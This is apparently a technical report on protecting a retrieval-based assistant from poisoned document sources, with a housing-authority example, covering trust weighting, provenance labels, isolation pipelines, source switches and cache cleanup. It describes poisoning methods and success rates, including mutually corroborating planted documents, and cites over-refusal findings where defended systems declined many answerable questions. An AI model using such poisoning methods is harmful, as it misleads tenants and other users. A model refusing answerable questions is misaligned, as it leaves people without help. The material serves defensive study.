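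A success rate can also make an attack look milder than it is. With no defence, the system gave the attacker's value in 16% of cases, but it was fully correct in only 42% and wrong or incomplete in some other way in the rest. The fabricated amendment notices produced no recorded successes, even though the system always repeated them. One notice lowered the height of guarding at the edge of a roof from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. The scoring marked the answers correct because they mentioned 1,100 mm, although the system also told the reader that an amendment had replaced that figure.

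For these reasons, anyone comparing defences needs the refusal rate and the accuracy on unpoisoned questions as well as the success rate, and someone should read a sample of the answers. Users can't make up for a bad defence by looking for signs of doubt in the answers. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of firmly worded answers, those with a "must" or "shall" and no hedging, fell by only 4.3 points. In another test, the model rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Answers it rated 5 were correct 91% of the time on the clean corpus and 62% on the poisoned one. When the attacker had targeted the question, answers rated 5 were correct 12% of the time.

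### Ranking trusted sources higher

Some unapproved sources are useful, so excluding them all seems harsh. A gentler policy ranks all sources together but gives trusted ones an advantage. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this policy on Aegis, a product that stores and retrieves an assistant's past conversations rather than official documents. The ranking arithmetic would be the same for both.

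Karunanidhi planted three short false exchanges for each of 120 questions, about 1.2% of everything stored. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The product's content screening stopped none of the 360 false entries, although it caught 83% of hidden commands in another test.

Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks each entry by a weighted sum:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

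Entries from the user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and entries from untrusted channels have 0. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one only if its lead in similarity is greater than

0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

With the product's original weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the required lead was 0.175. The false entries used the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of about 0.32, well above what they needed to win. Accuracy with this defence was 31.7%, not significantly different from accuracy without it. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%.

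Every untrusted entry in that experiment was false, though. Karunanidhi built two more collections to test what happens when an entry's trust label does not match its accuracy.

| Which entries were untrusted | Accuracy with trust ignored | Accuracy with a trust weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false ones and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The ones containing the right answers, with nothing false planted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

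The 70% in the second row makes the result look better than it is. None of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. In the third row, the ranking removed all the evidence for all 120 questions, but the assistant said it didn't know in 96% of its answers.

The housing authority could easily create the same problem. Suppose a tenant asks where the emergency shelter has moved. The city's web page answers her question and has a similarity of 0.80, while a passage of statute that only mentions shelters has 0.40. With the higher trust weight, the statute scores 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.425, and the web page scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. Enough passages like the statute would keep the address out of the top-k. With the original weights, the web page would rank higher than the statute, 0.48 to 0.345, but so would a planted page with equally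 relevant wording. The city's page and the planted page have the same trust value, so no choice of weights would rank the city's page above the planted one.

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of formula has no usable setting. Karunanidhi tested only two settings, and one in between might lose less. But that setting would still have to require a lead of more than 0.32 to stop these false entries, and honest untrusted evidence would then need the same lead. Karunanidhi deserves credit for reporting this about their own company's product, including that a default setting did nothing.

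Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, a limit on how many of the retrieved places untrusted text may fill, but has not built or tested one. If the housing authority's k is five, it might reserve one place for web pages. The shelter's address could then get through no matter how many statutes mention shelters, but so could a false page. Korn found that a single plain false passage misled an ordinary RAG system about half the time. A quota would keep false text from filling the list, but it would not control how the model used a false passage that got in.

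### Telling the model where text came from

A label leaves that decision to the model but gives it more information. Gracia's tests with corrected EU laws showed that a label can work extremely well when it determines which passage applies. A label such as "local newspaper" or "unverified" is harder to use because it gives only some indication of how likely the passage is to be right.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models respond to such labels. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, so that the models could not fall back on their training. They attributed the facts to invented sources and measured how much the labels changed the model's choice:

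shift towards A = probability of choosing A with labels − probability of choosing A without them

All the models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This helps an authority whose best sources are statutes and official guidance. But the researchers also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The system might choose the supplier's false income limit over the agency's correct one just because the false one appears in more chunks. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Most operators don't train their own models, and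 would do better to limit how many chunks from one source can repeat the same claim.

A model's stated preferences between sources do not always match its choices when facts conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared the two and found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had acted on. An operator should therefore test labels on sources that conflict, not just ask the model which sources it trusts. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and forced a choice between two answers, so newer assistants writing freely may behave differently.

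The way a source presents itself also affects how much weight models give it, and an attacker can control that presentation. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a work discussion in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention and one disagreed with the others. That source's influence grew sharply when it described a plausible method, and further when it added statistics. Mathematically impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

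The models could often spot the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the customer-retention claim by itself, it identified the impossible figure every time. In the group discussion, it questioned the figure in only 15% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the source.

Telling the models to check the numbers helped some of them, but it also made them rely less on good evidence. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the dissenting source and 1 means adopting its estimate, a checklist naming the exact flaws lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28 and on valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly too strong a term for Opus's results, since the drop was about twice as large for the impossible statistics. However, an operator would rarely know the flaw in advance, and one of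 the smaller models relied more on the impossible statistics with the same checklist.

Evidence on explicit warnings about particular documents is thinner. The building-regulations thesis cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which a credibility label on each entry cut the success rate of a graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it answered barely raised its score on a set of misleading questions, from 85.03 to 85.19.

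*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports a related experiment that varied who had supposedly written an earlier answer. Models rated the same text about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them instead of to another assistant. But in the comparison that used wrong answers, they corrected every one under both labels. The labels concerned authorship, not a document's credibility, but the result is a reason to measure how labels affect a model's actions as well as its ratings.

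The software should take every label from the provenance record and place it outside the chunk's text, since anyone can type "official source, verified" at the top of a web page.

### Keeping untrusted text from the writer

All the methods so far let the model that writes the answer read whatever text gets through. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, argue that this is the underlying weakness. Their system splits the work among four components:

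1. The extractor reads the retrieved documents and reduces each to short structured claims, with a note of the document each one came from.
2. The auditor compares the claims without seeing the documents and rejects those that look risky.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims and never sees the original text.

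The supplier's document might say, in persuasive prose, that a new notice has corrected all earlier income limits. The synthesiser would at most receive something like "income limit, household of three, 41,200". The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence is how much the answer would change without the claim, and support is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if its risk is above 0.65. If the false limit has an influence of 0.9 and no other document supports it, its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. If half of the comparable claims agree with it, its risk is 0.45 and it passes.

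The researchers tested the system on 241 questions from five collections, using planted documents optimised to survive ordinary processing. The undefended system endorsed the false claim 27.5% of the time. That rate fell to 14.3% with the best of the other defences and to 2.1% with Cordon-MAS.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a good prompt could do the same job. They prompted an ordinary RAG system to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and answer "I don't know" if in doubt. On two of the collections, this lowered endorsement of false claims only from 34% to 24%. Contradictions appeared in the model's reasoning, but it still endorsed the false claim, which they call a gap between monitoring and control. Pradhan and Goley found much the same with impossible statistics, using different models and a different task, which makes the finding more convincing. Operators therefore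 can't assume that suspicion expressed in a model's reasoning will affect its answer.

Separation has substantial drawbacks. Cordon-MAS cost 2.8 times as much to run as ordinary RAG, and it declined to answer 40% of questions even when no documents had been planted. The paper's figures imply that, out of 100 ordinary questions, it answered about 49 correctly and 11 wrongly, while the undefended system answered about 53 correctly and 47 wrongly. Losing four right answers to avoid 36 wrong ones is well worth it for questions about eviction deadlines, but people may prefer the undefended system for questions about office opening hours.

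The auditor's main weakness is that it counts agreement between documents without accounting for who wrote them. When the researchers planted several documents that supported one another, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit and the attack got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Four false chunks in separate files from the same supplier could corroborate one another in this way. A true income limit that appeared in only one document could fail the audit, because it would be influential but have no support.

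A provenance record would help with the first problem. The auditor could count all of the supplier's files as one source and give more weight to the agency that sets the limits. Yu and colleagues suggest adding provenance for this reason, but the system they tested treats all retrieved text as equally untrusted. An authority could also send statutes and official guidance straight to the synthesiser and use the extractor only for the feed, old tickets and web pages. That should reduce refusals, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. It would also remove the extractor's protection against tampered guidance.

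### Whether a cited document produced the answer

Staff could trace the tenant's wrong answer through its citation because the cited document contained the false limit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness*, by Wallat and colleagues, distinguishes correct citations, where the document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the document influenced what the model wrote. A citation can be correct without being faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree.

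In the building-regulations thesis, the documents an answer cited were not always the ones that determined its content. With one planted passage per question, every answer cited that passage, but only 11% to 16% gave its false value in place of the correct one. After the provenance filter had removed all the planted chunks, a few answers still gave the attacker's value because the wording had come through the graph. Someone checking the references in those answers would have found only genuine documents.

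The system also confused versions of a document, an error that was harder to notice. It correctly gave a limit of 7.5 metres but cited the 2019 edition instead of the 2026 table that contained the rule. Because the 2019 edition has the same number, a reader who checked the citation would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Software that checks whether a cited passage supports the answer can't solve this, because a planted passage can support a false answer. Without the provenance filter, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the thesis's answer check cited a planted passage, and those passages did support the answers. Planted text can also raise the checker's confidence, which averaged 0.74 for these answers and 0.64 for correct ones.

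A better test of whether a document mattered is to remove it and ask again. The thesis describes a defence called RAGuard, which removes each retrieved document in turn and flags those whose removal changes the answer. Repeating the runs would take a lot of computation for every question but would be practical for a complaint. If two chunks contain the same false limit, removing only one may not change the answer. Staff at the housing authority should therefore remove all the supplier's chunks together, and repeat the question several times both with and without them, because a model's answers vary.

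## Building a switch that disables one source

Staff can leave out the supplier's chunks to investigate one complaint, but a source switch has to leave them out for every question. At the housing authority, the switch has to hide 10,000 chunks within seconds, without rebuilding anything.

### One write, then a check on every question

As in the design by Xu and colleagues, the status database is separate from the vector database, which stores the embeddings. If the authority adds an entry for each source, the switch works like this:

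1. An authorised member of staff changes the supplier's entry in the status database from "on" to "off".
2. When a tenant asks a question, the vector database searches as usual and returns its best matches, including any from the supplier.
3. The software looks up the status of each match and drops the supplier's chunks.
4. The model receives the highest-ranked chunks that are left.

The first step in disabling a source is a single write that leaves the text and embeddings unchanged, so another write can undo it. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a similar method for AI training data. Revoking a contributor changes one tag on that person's record, and later queries leave out everything linked to that record. Deletion is a separate, later command.

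The authority will sometimes want to hide less than a whole source, so batches, documents and versions need switches too. A chunk should reach the model only if all of them are on:

usable = source on AND batch on AND document on AND version on

Under this rule, turning the feed back on does not restore a batch that somebody turned off for another reason.

An approval could also overwrite a revocation if a reviewer approves a quarantined document at almost the same time as a colleague revokes it, and the approval arrives last. Xu and colleagues prevent this with a compare-and-set, which changes an entry only if it is still in the expected state. The approval applies only to a quarantined document, so it would fail once the entry was marked "revoked".

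### A revocation mark does nothing by itself

The third step is easy to leave out because nothing visibly breaks without it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems that store facts for AI agents. Each system received an old policy and its replacement. One old policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. Nine models then chose an action using whatever the system returned.

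Two of the systems, mem0 and Graphiti, kept the old policy, marked as revoked, and still returned it in all 81 combinations of model and scenario. They also ranked it above the current policy. Mem0 normally filters out revoked facts and returned this one only because the researchers had changed a setting. Graphiti returned it by default.

| Protection | Trials in which the agent took the unsafe action |
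|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter on revoked facts before the model reads them | 0% |

The instruction did little because the model received only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which one was out of date. The filter on actions had an unrealistic advantage, because it had the revoked text to compare against, and it still let through many unsafe actions. These systems store short facts, but the lesson also applies to document collections. An operator who marks a supplier's documents as revoked and asks the model to ignore them has not disabled that source.

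Some products make the check impossible. Zep, for example, recorded revocations but did not pass the status to the application, so the application could not filter on it. Shen and colleagues built a tool to work around this problem. An early version guessed which of two conflicting facts was older from the order of the search results. On one system, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

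### Why the switch can't wait for deletion

The authority could instead rebuild its index without the feed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a full re-index is expensive and causes downtime, because the operator has to split, embed and upload the text again. The authority would have to process 90,000 chunks to hide 10,000. Until the rebuild finished, tenants would either get the false limit or have no assistant.

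Deleting only the supplier's chunks is quicker but may not take effect at once. Milvus, a widely used vector database, can return deleted items under its default settings because a search may read a slightly older version of the data, according to an explainer on DZone, a site for software developers.

Xu and colleagues treat containment and deletion as separate events. Containment is complete when searches stop returning a chunk, even if its embedding stays in the index for weeks. Staff can then delete the embedding and any other copies of the text without keeping a tenant waiting.

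### When the status database is down

If the software can't read a chunk's status, it must either use the chunk or drop it.

Using it is called failing open. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this as a design flaw and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. At the housing authority, staff would see "off" on their screens while tenants kept receiving the false limit.

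MITRE traces the flaw to designers who want to keep a product working and avoid support costs. Their concern about keeping products working is reasonable. In June 2025, a fault at Google Cloud disrupted services including Spotify and Discord for about seven hours. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, a system that checks requests against policies crashed on a policy with blank fields. Google promised to change the system so that it "fails open", according to the incident report reposted by Ventrata, a Google customer.

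But Google's new check was for quotas, and if a quota check stops working for an hour, some customers may use more than their share. The harm is greater when a source check stops working, because people receive text that staff have already decided is unsafe. Dropping the chunks is the better default for the housing authority, even though the assistant will then have nothing to answer from and should show a phone number instead.

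How much downtime this policy causes depends on how reliable the status database is. If the database is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the assistant is down for almost nine hours a year, compared with about five minutes at 0.001%. Google's paper *Zanzibar* describes a permission system that handles millions of checks a second, answers 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds and has been available more than 99.999% of the time. A housing authority won't match that engineering, but its assistant needs only a few lookups per question.

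The software can also keep working through short faults by saving a copy of the last status list and using it for, say, five minutes before dropping all sources. But if staff turn off a source while the software can't reach the database, that source could stay live for those five minutes.

The software should treat a blank or unknown status as "off", and staff should test that it does. Google had rolled out its faulty code region by region, but the code never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. The code that handles a disabled source will also rarely run. Staff can test it by turning off a minor source on a quiet day and asking a question that only that source can answer.

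### Filtering after the search or inside it

The design above filters after the search. The vector database returns the best matches regardless of status, and the software then drops the disabled ones. The usual alternative is to store a status with each embedding and have the database skip disabled chunks while it searches.

A third method first lists the allowed chunks, then compares the question with each of them. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) finds this most efficient when few items pass the filter. When most items pass, filtering during or after the search works best. With the feed off, 90% of the authority's chunks still pass, so the choice is between those two. Filtering after the search may lose little speed. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) compared pgvector,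 which filters after the search, with a version of the FAISS library that filters first. When most items passed, pgvector was about as fast or slightly faster.

Filtering after the search can leave too few chunks. In an example from the pgvector documentation, which pgEdge reproduces, a search scans 40 rows and only 10% of rows match the filter, so four remain on average. With the feed off, an average of 36 of the 40 would remain, which seems like enough.

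Unfortunately, the average says little about questions on the subsidy, where many of the best matches come from the feed. The usual remedy is to over-fetch, which means retrieving more chunks than the model needs. Suppose the model needs k chunks, the software fetches a times as many, and h is the share of the fetched chunks that are hidden:

chunks left = a × k × (1 − h)

This is less than k when

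h > 1 − 1/a

For k = 5, the limits are:

| a | Chunks fetched | Hidden share at the limit | Hidden chunks the search can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 75% | 15 |

If each search result had an independent 10% chance of coming from the feed, a search with a = 2 would leave too few chunks for only about one question in 6,800. But suppose seven of the ten best matches for the subsidy question come from the feed. Removing them leaves three, two fewer than the model should get. With a = 4, the software fetches 20 chunks, so even if 14 come from the feed, the remaining six are enough.

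Xu and colleagues measured these shortfalls with 30% of items hidden. They hid items at random, in clusters of similar meaning, or around the test questions, which they meant as a worst case.

| Which items were hidden | Share of the right results returned, a = 1 | Searches left short, a = 2 | Searches left short, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 70% | 0.7% | None |
| Clusters of similar items | 68% | 8% | None |
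| Those closest to the test questions | 38% | 26% | None |

The share of hidden items was the same in every row, so the differences come from where those items were. Disabling a specialised source like the supplier's feed probably has an effect similar to the third row's on questions about rents and income limits, and little effect on questions about parking. An operator should therefore choose *a* by testing on the questions that the source is most often used to answer, not on a random sample.

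Fetching four times as many chunks makes the search do more work, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much time that adds. They recommend the smallest value of *a* that avoids shortfalls. Another option is to fetch more chunks only when needed. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes a pgvector feature that keeps searching until enough results pass the filter or it reaches a set limit.

Filtering inside the index avoided the problem in these tests. It returned as many allowed results as requested whenever that many existed. However, a change of status takes time to reach the index.

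### How long a disabled chunk keeps appearing

Xu and colleagues tried both methods on Milvus. When the software checked the separate status database, no search returned a revoked item. When they updated a status field inside the index of Milvus Lite, a small version that runs within another program, 29% to 48% of the searches made immediately afterwards still returned the revoked item.

On the standalone version of Milvus, the delay depended on the consistency level, a setting that controls how up to date each search must be. *ConsistencyLevel*, by Milvus's maker Zilliz, defines the levels in the second column.

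| Consistency level | What a search can miss | Measured after updating the index |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nothing | No outdated results in 200 changes per test |
| Session | Changes made in other sessions | No outdated results in 200 changes per test |
| Bounded | By default, changes from the last five seconds | Median delay of about 0.3 seconds |
| Eventually | Recent changes, with no stated limit | Median delay of about 0.3 seconds |

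An operator who never changes this setting is likely to get one of the slower levels. Zilliz's *Consistency Level* lists Bounded as the default on the company's hosted service. The Session level could mislead someone testing a switch, because the person who turned the source off may see it disappear immediately while tenants, whose searches run in other sessions, still get its chunks.

The 0.3-second figure comes from a single run on one machine with 200 items, and a repeat on a second machine was too unstable to give an estimate. Five seconds is safer for planning with the Bounded setting. Neither delay matters much to an authority that gets a question every two minutes, but a service that answers 100 questions a second could give 500 more answers in five seconds.

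For a whole source, the number of updates may be a bigger concern. The Milvus version in the test could not update only a record's status field, so the researchers replaced the whole record each time. Hiding the feed that way would take 10,000 replacements, and some could fail and leave the source partly enabled.

The authority could avoid this by adding a condition to each search, such as "source is not the supplier's feed". The index would need no update, because the source label on each embedding never changes. The software would still read the list of disabled sources from the status database. Xu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would become unwieldy if staff had disabled thousands of separate documents. For a handful of sources, it should take effect quickly and still return a full set of results. The check after the search can stay as a second safeguard.

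### Choosing between the source, the batch and the document

Xu and colleagues tested disabling the whole source, the batch or only the exact items, and each method removed every poisoned item. Collateral removal was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and 0% by exact item. Those percentages depend on how much of each source and batch the researchers had poisoned, so they show the direction of the effect but don't predict its size elsewhere. Reaching 0% requires staff to know exactly which items are poisoned.

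In the housing authority's case, suppose the four false chunks came in four documents of three chunks each, all in the 3 November delivery.

| What staff turn off | Sound chunks lost | False chunks still live |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's feed | 9,996 | 0 |
| The delivery of 3 November | 396 | 0 |
| The document that the tenant's answer cited | 2 | 3 |
| All four documents, once staff have found them | 8 | 0 |
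| The four false chunks, once staff have found them | 0 | 0 |

When the tenant complains, the only narrow action staff can take is the one in the third row, although the last two rows look ideal. That action leaves three-quarters of the problem in place.

Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. If someone may have stolen the supplier's password, the evidence supports blocking the whole source, even if only one chunk looks wrong. If the supplier shows that an employee misread a column in one spreadsheet, and staff find no errors in earlier deliveries, staff can narrow the block to the batch. After comparing all 400 chunks with the agency's official figures, they can narrow it again to four documents.

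Each time they narrow the block, they should turn off the smaller unit before turning the larger one back on. Otherwise, the false limits would briefly return.

The choice also determines what happens to text that arrives later. Turning off the feed keeps future deliveries out of answers, while turning off one batch lets the next delivery through, possibly with the same error. Turning off a document blocks its next version even if that version has the correct limit, whereas turning off only version 7 would allow a corrected version 8. Staff should not bring back version 6 as a stopgap, because it contains last year's limits.

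Hiding single chunks keeps the most text available but can remove context that the remaining chunks need. If chunk 2 holds the income limits and chunk 3 explains exceptions to them, a model that receives only chunk 3 may try to infer the missing limits. In most cases, a whole document is a sensible minimum unit to disable.

### Models often answer anyway

When the feed is off, the corpus no longer contains the answers to some questions. The search will then return the next-best chunks, which may be about another subsidy or another year.

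In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so text giving the supplier's false limit would count as sufficient. They found that when the text was insufficient, leading models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Retrieval also made models decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%.

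Retrieval is meant to cause some of that fall, because the documents supplied answers. But the researchers suspect that having any documents at all makes a model more confident.

Those models are now old, and newer research has found somewhat different results. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. The answers to 300 questions appeared only on pages created after that copy was made. This resembles disabling a source, because the corpus had plenty of related text but lacked the needed fact.

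| | Admitted not knowing, when the corpus had no answer | Accuracy when the corpus had the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches, if the model asked for them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Here, retrieval made models more likely to report that information was missing. The studies probably disagree because Thakur and colleagues counted only unanswerable questions in that column, while Joren and colleagues' percentages include answerable ones. In both studies, models often answered when they should not have. In the Minecraft test, larger and newer models were no better at reporting that information was missing.

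Further searches added almost no accuracy and made models less likely to report that they had no answer. Korn found that an agent that can search again is better at resisting a false passage, but searching again may also lead it to accept an unsuitable passage when the right one is missing.

Many of the bad answers were false claims that something did not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, which the game had added after the wiki was copied, one model replied that it was not a recognised item and would give no protection. Similarly, a tenant who is told "There is no such subsidy" may well believe it and never apply, which could be worse than getting a slightly wrong income limit.

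The models in that test were given no warning that their information might be incomplete. The housing authority knows exactly what is missing and can state this in the model's instructions. Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning helps, but adding one takes almost no effort.

### Refusing, using other sources or relying on memory

When a disabled source leaves a gap, the assistant can decline to answer, use the remaining sources with a notice, or fall back on what the model learned in training.

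Answering from the model's memory is the weakest choice for facts like income limits. In the Minecraft test, accuracy without retrieval was about a third of accuracy with it, and a local income limit is no more likely to be in a model's training data than the details of a popular game. Joren and colleagues found that models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when given insufficient text, but they attribute some of these answers to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and others to facts the model already knew. That success rate is not good enough for telling a tenant whether she can afford to stay in her home.

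Declining every question that touches the feed is safe but wasteful, and models already decline too much in some settings. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that one large model, Qwen3-235B, declined 12% of questions for which it had enough evidence, and that smaller models tended to do so more often. Training a model to decline can make this worse. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, one model trained this way reported that evidence was missing in 89.3% of the cases where it was, up from 35.7% before training, but attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered.

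A tenant's question often has several parts, and the missing source may affect only one of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions on subjects such as immigration and university admissions. In most cases, the reference material covered only some of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover.

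This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, but such a large improvement from one sentence is encouraging. The models still made a subtler error, which was to state things more firmly than the material did. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score was 6.5. When Mohammadi used a stronger model to grade the answers, it found an unsupported addition in 17% to 19% of the parts that the material did cover. In the housing authority's case, a model could easily change "most households of three" to "all households of three".

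The instruction is much less useful if one of the remaining sources is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to decline if the documents did not contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when Setiawan added a passage with a false answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the false claim. The models were looking for an answer without checking whether it was right. Larger models may do better where they have something to check the claim against.

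So before the assistant answers from other sources, someone should check that those sources are current and did not copy their figures from the feed. With that done, the authority could handle questions as follows:

| Question | What the other sources contain | Response |
|---|---|---|
| When is the housing office open? | The full answer | Answer normally, with no notice |
| What is the income limit for three people? | The current limit, in agency guidance | Answer from the guidance, with a notice that one source is unavailable |
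| How do I apply, and do I earn too much? | The procedure but not the limit | Explain the procedure, say that the limit is unavailable and give a phone number |
| What is the income limit for three people? | Nothing, or only last year's limit | Decline, explain that the figure is temporarily unavailable and give a phone number |

The software has to determine when to show the notice. Users would soon ignore a banner on every answer, and the model can't be relied on to mention a source it wasn't given. Filtering after the search makes this simple, because the software has the list of chunks it dropped. If any of the supplier's chunks would have been among the top five, it can add a fixed notice to the answer. A tenant who asks about office hours would see no notice, because the question would match none of those chunks. If the vector database filters during the search, the software doesn't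 receive the hidden matches and would need a second search to count them.

The system should pass the model only the count and the source's name, since passing the hidden text would defeat the switch. If staff disabled the source because it exposed confidential information, even its name may reveal too much, so a general notice that some information is unavailable is safer.

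## Copies that remain after a source is disabled

Turning off the supplier's feed keeps its 10,000 chunks out of search results. By then, the assistant may have been answering from them for weeks, and other software may have summarised them, stored answers based on them or copied the index to another machine. A source switch that filters only search results leaves these derived copies in place, and any of them can bring the false income limit back.

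| Derived copy | How the false limit returns | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached answers | The assistant reuses a stored answer without searching | Delete answers that used the source, or empty the cache |
| Summaries | A stored overview of the subsidy includes the figure | Withdraw it and write a new one from the other sources |
| Knowledge-graph descriptions | The model receives a description written partly from the feed | Delete the description and extract it again |
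| Assistant memory | The assistant remembers that a tenant earns too much | Delete the entry, or ask the user to |
| Search replicas | One copy of the index has not received the change | Confirm the change on every replica |
| Backups | A restore brings back the text and the old "on" setting | Reapply all revocations before reopening |
| Answers users saved | Someone relies on a printout or pastes it into another document | Tell the people affected, and search the corpus for pasted text |

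The cache is easy to overlook because it returns stored answers without a search. If cached answers last 24 hours and a tenant asks about the subsidy every two minutes, the assistant could repeat the false limit up to 720 times after staff turn off the feed. Staff should empty the cache after the switch has taken effect. If they empty it first, a question that arrives between the two steps could put the false limit back. The software should also not cache any answer that it started writing before the switch took effect.

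Saved answers can re-enter the corpus under another source's name. If an employee pastes the assistant's reply into a procedures manual, the false limit becomes part of the "internal procedures" source, and turning off the feed no longer removes it.

Clearing these copies is much easier if each one has a lineage record listing the chunks that went into it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding the affected copies, invalidating them, removing unauthorised cached versions and rebuilding from authorised material. It also says that forgetting is the least-measured part of an assistant's memory, because developers usually test whether a system can retrieve what it stored and rarely test whether a deleted fact still reaches an answer.

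### An excluded amendment that still reached the model

The provenance filter in the building-regulations experiment dropped chunks from unlisted documents after the search, much as a source switch drops chunks from a disabled source. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested the filter with a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance. Yingyan He wrote 20 questions that depended on the amendment and ran each three times in three configurations.

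| Configuration | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Amendment not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| Amendment indexed but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| Amendment indexed and approved | 16 of 20 |

If the filter had really excluded the amendment, the second row should have looked like the first. To find out why it didn't, Yingyan He captured the full text that the model received. This was possible for the 16 questions on which the amendment had distinctive wording, and each was captured three times. The wording appeared in the knowledge graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions, but it did not appear among the retrieved chunks in any of the 48 captures. When the amendment was not in the index, the wording did not appear anywhere.

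LightRAG writes these descriptions during indexing. It merges material from several documents into one description and keeps no record of which document supplied which part. The filter checked the provenance of chunks but could not check that of the descriptions.

In this test the leak was helpful because the amendment was genuine, but poisoned text leaked the same way. With the filter on, 4 to 11 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value, depending on the batch. For two of the affected questions, Yingyan He checked six captures and found the false claim only in the graph's descriptions each time, never in the chunks.

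The captures cover only 18 questions on one system, so they give little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. But the cause is general, because a system that merges text without recording its sources can't later remove one of them.

Staff can't safely edit one source out of a merged description, so they have to delete the whole description and have the software rewrite it without that source. If they don't know which descriptions drew on the source, they have to rebuild the entire graph. Until that is done, they can turn the graph off and have LightRAG search chunks alone. In a single pass over the clean corpus, 92% to 95% of the answers this mode gave were correct.

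The thesis recommends recording the provenance of each description. The switch could then hide any description that a disabled source had contributed to, but this might also hide a lot of information from sources that are still enabled. All six of the housing authority's sources probably contribute to its description of "rent subsidy", so disabling any one of them would hide that description.

### Noticing a stale summary and repairing it

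A stored summary needs two things after its source changes: the system has to notice that the summary is out of date, and it has to produce a correct replacement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured these separately for facts that assistants derive from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. For items whose correct value has changed:

accuracy = (1 − m) × r + m × a

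Here m is the share of changes the system misses, r is the share of its replacements that are right, and a is the share of the other items that are right anyway.

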